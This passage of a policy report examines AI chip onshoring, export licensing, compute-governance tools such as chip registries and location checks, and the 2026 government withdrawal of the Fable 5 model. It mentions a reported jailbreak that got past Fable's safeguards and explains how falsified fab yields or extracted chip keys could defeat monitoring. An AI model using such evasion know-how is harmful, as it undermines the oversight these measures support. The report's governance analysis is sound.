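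The rule is weakest where the seller does not know who the customer really is. A Chinese company can set up a firm in a third country and order chips through it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required fabs and packaging companies to carry out a set of checks and to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption. This sharply narrowed a fast track for foreign designers' orders, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), with consequences for Samsung's contract chipmaking and for Korean packaging firms, even though South Korea had not changed any of its own laws.

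Legal authority also does little if companies doubt anyone will enforce it. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, and some sellers seem to have concluded that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could now buy freely. BIS issued guidance correcting this a year later. By then hundreds of thousands of chips may have been sold this way, according to a supply-chain source quoted by Reuters and cited in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). The guidance did not make data centres stop using those chips. An American fab would not have prevented the sales, since the uncertainty was about who could buy finished accelerators in countries like Malaysia.

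### What an American fab adds

In Phoenix, federal agents can get a warrant to search the plant and seize wafers or records. A court can order managers to hand over documents or stop a shipment, and hold them in contempt if they refuse. To investigate a plant in Taiwan, American investigators need the cooperation of TSMC or the Taiwanese government.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also require a company to accept certain contracts and fill them before others when national defence calls for it. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. The president's power to act without Congress is limited. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

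If the US government ordered TSMC to put 1,000 wafers of Blackwell processors ahead of Apple's phone chips in Phoenix, those wafers would be enough for at most 32,000 accelerators, at 32 per wafer. The order would not bind the companies in Asia that supply the packaging and memory, but it could cover packaging once the packaging plants in Arizona open.

Akimitsu borrows a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state that controls a central point in a network can deny others access to it, and can also watch what passes through. The foreign direct product rule already gives Washington most of the power to deny others access to AI chips. A domestic fab adds more to Washington's ability to monitor chip production than to its ability to deny access, because officials can compare TSMC's records with the wafers on the factory floor.

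A TSMC plant on US soil also gives the United States a stronger hold on the company. TSMC's shares already traded in New York, but a plant worth tens of billions of dollars is much harder to abandon than a stock listing. Washington could use that exposure to influence what TSMC does in Taiwan. This influence may matter more than the power to search the plant, although it is harder to measure.

A fab's location doesn't affect who supplies it. The Dutch government can license exports of ASML's machines and parts, and the South Korean government can do the same for memory. American pressure on both countries comes from trade, security ties and the foreign direct product rule, all of which would exist without a factory in Phoenix.

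A fully domestic supply chain would even take some chips outside export licensing, the system Washington uses most. Export licences apply when a chip leaves the United States, or when someone moves it between or within foreign countries. An accelerator made in Phoenix, packaged in Peoria and installed in Texas never needs one, so officials have no licence to attach conditions to. The same is true of Taiwanese accelerators once they reach Texas. The government would need domestic law or contracts to impose security or reporting conditions on American data centres.

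### How licence conditions carry oversight to the Gulf

Licence conditions can give the US government some influence over how a foreign company runs a facility outside the US. The company accepts the conditions to get the chips, and complies with them so that it can keep getting more. This influence weakens once the company has as many chips as it needs.

The main test has been in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not spell out those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how much oversight the US gained from the approvals. In January the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for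 the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) asked the department to publish the requirements.

That same month, the government published a rule on H200 sales to China that shows in more detail what a licence can require (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what is sold to customers in the United States. The seller also has to show that the order will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from American customers. That last condition affects how companies allocate production in Taiwan, even though no American fab is involved.

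The terms for the UAE changed completely in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence in general, but these buyers no longer do:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

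G42 has reportedly promised to become mostly American-owned. If it and Core42 have not become US companies by the April deadline, they will have to apply to keep their status.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticised the change because the security conditions had depended on the licences. Without licences, it argued, the United States had lost its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres and much of its ability to see what happens inside them. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by then, so the old conditions had covered little hardware, but they would have mattered more for the much larger purchases G42 can now make.

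The remote-use part of that criticism is now out of date. Until November, US export controls generally did not cover renting out computing power. BIS took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

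The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

That is tiny compared with a frontier training site. Owners cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among data centres that operate as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies if a site changes its customers after the chips arrive. Sites that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

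This rule should also apply to the UAE's approved buyers, because BIS put it in Part 744 of the export regulations, which covers end uses and end users, and the July text leaves all of that part's licence requirements in place. G42 would therefore need permission to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The November rule does not bring back the individual security and reporting conditions. Humain gained nothing from the July change and still needs licences, so Washington can keep attaching conditions to its purchases.

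The November rule also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. In all of these countries the host government still controls the data centres, so Washington would have to ask the UAE, for example, to shut one down in Abu Dhabi.

### How the EU reaches models through its market

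The European Union has few frontier developers and makes almost no AI chips, but it has about 450 million residents whom developers want to sell to. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco has the same duties under the Act whether its chips were made in Phoenix or Tainan.

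All providers of such models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Belfield puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days:

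10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) = 29 days

The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test it, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through technical access that may include source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

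The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or stop a training run there. A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a model off the European market, though it then gives up the revenue from that market. With or without American onshoring, the EU therefore has the most power over commercial products and the least over models that a company uses only internally, outside Europe.

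### What would Taiwan and the other suppliers lose?

Taiwan stands to lose the most oversight when chip production moves to the United States, because its laws mostly don't cover chips made abroad with Taiwanese technology. The US foreign direct product rule can cover chips made abroad with American technology, and no US ally has a meaningful equivalent, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston. Both governments can therefore restrict exports of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American machines, but only the United States can restrict exports of one that TSMC makes in Arizona with Taiwanese know-how.

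Taiwan would still have authority over TSMC's headquarters and research. It reviews large foreign investments by its chipmakers, and its officials want the newest processes used in Taiwan before they go abroad. On the earlier estimates, Arizona will account for roughly 6 to 11 per cent of TSMC's advanced output in 2030, so Taiwan would keep its territorial powers over most of the rest. Its bargaining position could weaken while Arizona's share is still small if the plants there make the chips that Washington cares about most.

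Allied governments' powers can also change. The CSIS study found that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a restricted list, but three months later Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list.

The Netherlands loses nothing, because each new American fab is another customer for ASML. In 2023 the Dutch government used an EU provision on public security to require export licences for chipmaking machines that international agreements did not cover. It could in principle delay a machine or spare part bound for Phoenix, though it has no obvious reason to. EU member states enforce export controls individually, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that this could expose the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation if it follows American demands. Japan is in a similar position. It has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023, and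 it supplies a large share of the materials that American fabs need.

South Korea would lose a little control, since American inspectors will be able to enter SK Hynix's Indiana plant, but Seoul could still restrict the Korean memory dies that the plant will stack. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot slow China's progress substantially without cooperation from the countries that make memory and chipmaking equipment. The same dependence would limit any other restriction Washington tried to impose alone on the supply of AI hardware.

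The last column below assumes that the announced American plants open, without assuming any change in the law.

| Government | Power | December 2026 | After onshoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Search TSMC's fabs and direct their production | One fab, 3 to 5% of advanced output | Several fabs, about 6 to 11% in 2030 |
| United States | License exports of AI chips made abroad | Yes, if made with US technology | No change |
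| United States | Inspect data centres, where domestic law allows | About 72% of world AI compute | No change from fabs alone |
| Taiwan | Inspect TSMC's fabs and license their exports | Nearly all advanced output | Most of it, but none of Arizona's |
| Taiwan | Hold back advanced packaging | Roughly 90% of supply | Less, as Arizona plants open |
| Netherlands | Hold back EUV machines and parts | All of the supply | No change |
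| Japan | Hold back equipment and materials | Large share of several inputs | Little change |
| South Korea | Hold back high-bandwidth memory | Most of the supply | Dies as before, less of the stacking |
| European Union | Fine a developer or bar its model | Yes, for models on the EU market | No change |
| UAE | Inspect or shut data centres on its territory | Yes | No change |

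## Would making chips in one country make AI safety rules easier to enforce?

Governments have so far used their powers over AI hardware mainly to decide which countries may buy it. Compute governance would use the same powers to enforce safety rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without official approval. Officials can enforce such a ban only if they know who has enough chips to break it. Making chips in the United States would give American officials better production records. But those records would leave out most of the world's new chips this decade, and other governments might find them harder to check than the records that exist now.

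### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. It argues that compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Compute is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a customer, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Chips are easier to find, withhold and count because very few companies can make them.

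The paper rates compute high on all four properties and rates no other input to AI (data, algorithms or skilled staff) high on any. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the basic contrast is hard to dispute, because anyone can copy a dataset in an afternoon while a new leading-edge fab takes years to build.

Most proposals focus on training because it needs far more hardware in one place than using the finished model does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but that a cluster of a few can run it. Regulators therefore have only a few very large sites to watch during training, but once people have copies of the model, they could be running it almost anywhere.

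Sastry and colleagues do not claim that regulating compute is enough. A specialised model, such as one built for military use, could be dangerous without needing many chips. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so their approach would miss such models.

### How the records would fit together

A government that wanted to account for every accelerator would start at the fab, which would report how many wafers it processed and how many working dies they yielded. The packaging plant would assign each finished accelerator a unique ID and record it in a registry. Owners would then report every sale, move and disposal. Location checks would confirm that an accelerator was at its registered location, and inspectors at data centres would compare the installed machines with the registry and the electricity bill. Officials would have a reason to investigate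 if any two records didn't match.

No government runs such a system, and parts of it do not exist yet. Ansari rates 20 possible tools by how close they are to use. These are the most relevant:

| Tool | What officials would learn | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade-data analysis | Where chips cross borders | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
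| Power monitoring | Whether a site could hold a large cluster | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Chip registry | Who owns each accelerator | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where each accelerator is | Needs engineering |
| On-chip metering | How much computing each accelerator has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a particular model | Needs research |
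| Joint approval of training runs | Whether every required party agreed | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

Location checks are cheaper than they sound. A server in a known place sends the accelerator a random number, and the accelerator signs it with a secret key stored in the chip and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

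maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is too close to be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

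An accelerator's location does not reveal what it is being used for. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. But nobody in those tests was trying to fool it, and even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a cloud company ran 1,000 jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software misclassified about 5 per cent of each kind, it would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others. Inspectors would need further evidence before they accused anyone.

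### Where the chip-security bills stand

Congress is considering a much more limited version of this system. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to do so (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

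The required "chip security mechanism" could be hardware, software or a periodic audit at the buyer's site, so Congress could pass the bill without any chip ever reporting its location. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit and wants random inspections instead. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in private, though not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's announcement on 30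 November is better evidence. It said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it for the first time, along with other limits on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Congressional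 leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the tracking rules could still change.

Like export licensing, the House version would apply only to chips that leave the United States or move to or within a foreign country. It would help catch smugglers, but officials would learn very little from it about who was training frontier models, because most AI compute is in American data centres.

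### What a week of wafers can show

Fab records are useful because a large number of accelerators comes from a small number of wafers. If two-thirds of the 65 or so Blackwell dies on a wafer are good enough to use, each wafer yields about 43, and each accelerator needs two:

100,000 accelerators × 2 dies = 200,000 dies

200,000 ÷ 43 = about 4,700 wafers

4,700 ÷ 20,000 wafers a month = 0.23 months, or about a week

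The two-thirds yield is an assumption, since TSMC does not publish its yields. The figure of 20,000 wafers a month comes from TSMC's original plan for its first Arizona fab. At 25 wafers to a carrier, a week's output would ship in fewer than 200 carriers, which an inspector could count in a morning.

The number of accelerators depends on yield as well as the number of boxes. The same wafers would make about 69,000 accelerators if 45 per cent of the dies worked and about 137,000 if 90 per cent did. An inspector therefore also needs the fab's test results, which chipmakers guard closely because customers and competitors could learn a lot from them.

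A small false entry could also hide many chips. Understating the yield by one percentage point would hide about 1,500 accelerators in that week. That would add up to about 78,000 over a year if the whole fab made Blackwell processors, but the fab also serves Apple, so the true figure would be lower. The 1,500 accelerators would draw about 1.5 megawatts before cooling, at about a kilowatt each, and many ordinary industrial sites could supply that without attracting attention.

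Inspectors could catch this kind of cheating by comparing different companies' records. A Blackwell accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 1,500 hidden accelerators would use about 12,000 stacks. TSMC's figures would not match those of SK Hynix or another memory supplier. The check works best when the companies are independent and answer to different governments, because they are then harder to coordinate in falsifying their records. An entirely American supply chain would put the processor and memory records, now split mainly between Taiwan and South Korea, under one government.

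### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In his paper, he examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He envisages an agreement in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check on each other. Governments that only wanted to slow AI down or require safety tests would need much of the same monitoring.

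He calls the concentration of the chip supply chain an asset that governments should actively preserve. If a handful of fabs make every advanced AI chip, inspectors have few sites to watch and can register each chip before anyone buys it, which is much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. He therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment that, at a minimum, restrict it to countries that would probably accept inspections under a future agreement.

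The MATCH Act would apply part of this advice to China by restricting what ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell and service there. Its sponsors want to slow China rather than prepare for joint inspections, so even if the act preserves the concentration, it may make an agreement with China less likely.

Ansari expects this concentration to weaken as China builds up its own chip industry and new training methods make large clusters less necessary. He suggests chipmaking could become too dispersed to support hardware controls by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are illustrative rather than forecasts from a model.

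On-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough of the world's accelerators. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, only the fastest version would be ready in time. A registry and inspections could start much sooner, which is a good reason not to delay them until the more ambitious tools are ready.

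Strict export controls could also shorten the time available. Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire because the rival state develops its own technology faster, while very loose ones let buyers get round the rules. The most effective controls fall in between. This complicates Barnett's advice, because equipment controls meant to keep chipmaking concentrated could encourage a second supply chain. Such a model can show that this effect is possible, but not whether today's controls are already too strict.

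### From few factories to one country

Barnett's argument depends on having few places to inspect, in countries that would let inspectors in. Those places can be in different countries, and the argument gives no particular reason to move them from Taiwan to Arizona.

For the next several years, onshoring will add places to inspect, because TSMC is expanding in both Taiwan and Arizona. Inspectors would have to visit the new American fabs, packaging plants and memory plant as well as the existing ones in Asia. By the earlier estimates, complete records from Phoenix would cover only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2030.

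An extra TSMC fab creates less work for inspectors than an extra chipmaker would, because one company can report on all its sites in the same way. But the CHIPS Act also pays Intel and Samsung to make leading-edge chips in the United States. If they win large orders for AI processors, inspectors will have to understand the records and yields of three companies. Having three suppliers would give buyers more choice and protect them if one failed, but it would make chips harder to track.

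Inspecting a few more American fabs would be manageable. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, many of which make no AI processors. But the new fabs wouldn't make inspection any easier unless Taiwan, South Korea and the United States agreed to combine their records.

If the United States eventually made all its own chips, American regulators could check production without asking a foreign government. But records from American data centres would be more useful for enforcing safety rules on developers in the United States, and officials could require those records now if Congress gave them the power.

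### Chips and progress that fab records miss

Even complete records from every TSMC fab would leave out the accelerators already in use. Their share could fall quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in the first year of a registry, as it did in 2025, new chips would make up two-thirds of the total by the end of that year:

1 − 1/3 = 67 per cent after one year

1 − 1/9 = 89 per cent after two years

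With slower growth, the registry would take longer to catch up. The older chips would also still exist, and Barnett warns that their number matters more than their share. A group training a dangerous model in secret would need only enough hidden chips for one training run, and smugglers may already have taken enough into China for several.

Records kept by TSMC and its suppliers would also not cover most of the accelerators that Chinese companies make in China. That gap will widen if China's chip programme succeeds, and moving TSMC's production from Taiwan to the United States would not narrow it.

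Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 100,000 accelerators today:

| Yearly improvement | Accelerators needed after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | about 33,000 | about 11,000 |
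| 60 times | about 1,700 | about 28 |

At the slow rate, inspectors could still find the site two years later by its power use alone. At the fast rate, the accelerators would fit in a single room, and no registry could account for every group that small. The estimates are too far apart to show how long compute governance would remain practical, but they help explain why Barnett's plan includes limits on some AI research. Research would be much harder to police than factories, and scientists would object strongly to the limits.

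Developers may also learn to train large models without a large site. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on machines on several continents, connected by ordinary internet. In one project, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale. If they can, power monitoring would become much less useful, and officials would depend more on knowing who owned each chip.

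### Would other governments trust American records?

A country that limits its own AI development will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. The United States can rely on its own inspectors to enforce a domestic rule, but an agreement with China would need evidence that Beijing could check for itself. Some of that evidence would be harder to get if chips were made in the United States.

Epoch AI could estimate how much compute each country has because nearly all advanced accelerators pass through customs when they leave Taiwan. An accelerator made and installed in the United States would not appear in any country's trade data. American officials would know more about it than about one made in Taiwan, but researchers and foreign governments would know less.

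The country that makes the chips could also tamper with them. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips, because a hidden weakness added during design, manufacturing or packaging would affect an entire production run. Chinese officials raised a similar fear in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 accelerators after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

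China also objects to the controls themselves. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the three chip bills as such a threat when congressional leaders moved to add them to the defence bill in July 2026. A government that expects American location checks to help keep chips away from it has little reason to accept those checks as neutral evidence, however well they work.

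Rivals have nevertheless agreed to intrusive inspections before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to monitor nuclear sites. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. It let Soviet inspectors outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, check what left the gates, while American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. Chinese inspectors could in principle do this job in Phoenix, but it would be harder because a single box of wafers, which can contain the processors for hundreds of accelerators, is easier to hide than a missile.

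### International alternatives

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would help member countries benefit from AI and would also check that their rules for frontier developers worked. It would start by testing models and connecting the national institutes that already test them, and would later audit data centres.

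A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because only those whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips. Members would first give each chip a unique identity and set up a registry, then track chips between owners with random audits, and later add security features to the chips themselves. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. This concentration makes the agreement look practical, but he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

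The nuclear comparison also has weaknesses. The IAEA depends on the consent of the countries it inspects. Radiation detectors can pick up nuclear material at a border, but an accelerator in a suitcase gives off no signal. Ansari argues that inspectors need only chips that show evidence of tampering, not tamper-proof ones. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips without much trouble, but altering thousands would be slow and expensive, and random checks would have a good chance of finding some.

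He recommends starting with domestic rules, then making agreements between pairs of countries, and only then a global treaty. That order suits the technology, because the tools that a treaty needs most are the least developed. Some researchers want chips to require approval from a majority of governments before a large training run can start, so that no one country controls the decision. Nobody has built a prototype, and someone would still have to decide what happens when a government doesn't reply.

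The United States and China could take smaller steps sooner. Barnett suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and share information about what their models can do. Each side could check some of the other's claims with satellite images and estimates of electricity use. Sharing this information would give officials practice before they had to negotiate over inspections, but it would not reveal a small hidden cluster.

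Onshoring would weaken the main incentive in Belfield's plan. A threat to cut off chip imports works only on countries that need them, and the United States now imports nearly all of its finished accelerators. Taiwan would be very unlikely to withhold them from its most important military supporter, but under Belfield's rules the United States would still need certification like every other country. If it made all its own accelerators, it could ignore the agency without losing its supply. Other governments could then pressure it only through the parts and equipment it still bought abroad, mainly Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines.

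## Would the United States use this power for safety, and who could check it?

If onshoring leaves other governments with less influence over American AI, more depends on how the US government uses the powers it already has. Almost all the evidence of how it uses them comes from 2026. The government made one developer withdraw two models, persuaded another to limit a launch, set up a program to examine models before release, and collected safety promises from six companies. None of these steps involved a chip fab. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a system in which developers need official approval in practice, although no statute requires it.

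### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against that kind of misuse. Three days later it received a Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

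The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced the decision to a report from Amazon and called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

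Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the risk. The company says it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. It also expects someone to find one eventually.

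On 26 June, Commerce let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic first made several commitments, including to look actively for security problems and deal with them.

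Within hours, the order cut off access to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without restricting any chips. If the department had instead stopped wafers from leaving Phoenix, Fable would have kept running on chips already in data centres. Control over chip production matters more for developers who don't take orders from the US government.

On 26 June OpenAI, which had not received a letter, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to start that way. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, argues that Anthropic's treatment worked as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but its chief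 executive called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access.

### Was the withdrawal legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, its export-control bureau, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. Bloomberg obtained this letter and published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreign nationals of every country and did not say what military use it had in mind.

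It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send requests and receive answers without ever seeing its code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

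Commerce could reply that access to a model does give away some of the technology, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds that the same rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from the program. Commerce's position is stronger for foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights themselves.

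Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to stop. In an essay on the president's June order on AI, Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Fable case suggests that courts may act more slowly than that. The department used a doubtful power for less than three weeks and obtained commitments from the company before giving it up.

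### A voluntary framework that remains secret

President Trump had signed that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Officials also help choose the trusted partners.

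The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. The June withdrawal did not strictly contradict that promise, because Commerce relied on export law rather than on the order, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. But the promise protects developers much less if another law can produce the same result.

The White House says it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal offices for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner's open questions still included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

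There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, such as the hacking tests, because publishing them would show attackers what officials fear most and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the names of the participating companies, the time limits or the grounds on which officials may object to a release. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders could not find out if someone did.

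Critics on the right reached the same conclusion about the framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June, before agencies had finished it.

The framework could also be too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, that officials may define the covered models too narrowly and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money. The researchers also see a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards AI security, such as preventing cyberattacks. Every model the government has held back so far raised fears about hacking, which supports their view.

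In 2024, Belfield proposed much wider domestic rules, which he would enforce by preventing any developer that refused oversight from accumulating enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. The government now does only part of what he proposed, mostly through cooperation.

| What Belfield would ask of frontier developers | Federal position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Notice of large training runs, and later a risk assessment or official approval | No general requirement since January 2025 |
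| Stronger protection of model weights against theft | Voluntary work with security agencies |
| Usage reports from the largest data centres | No general requirement |
| Safety tests, and later an official decision on release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, focused on hacking |

Belfield compares approval of a training run to the permission regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If regulators review a model only at release, the developer has already finished training it, and its staff may have been using it for months.

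### What six companies promised in September

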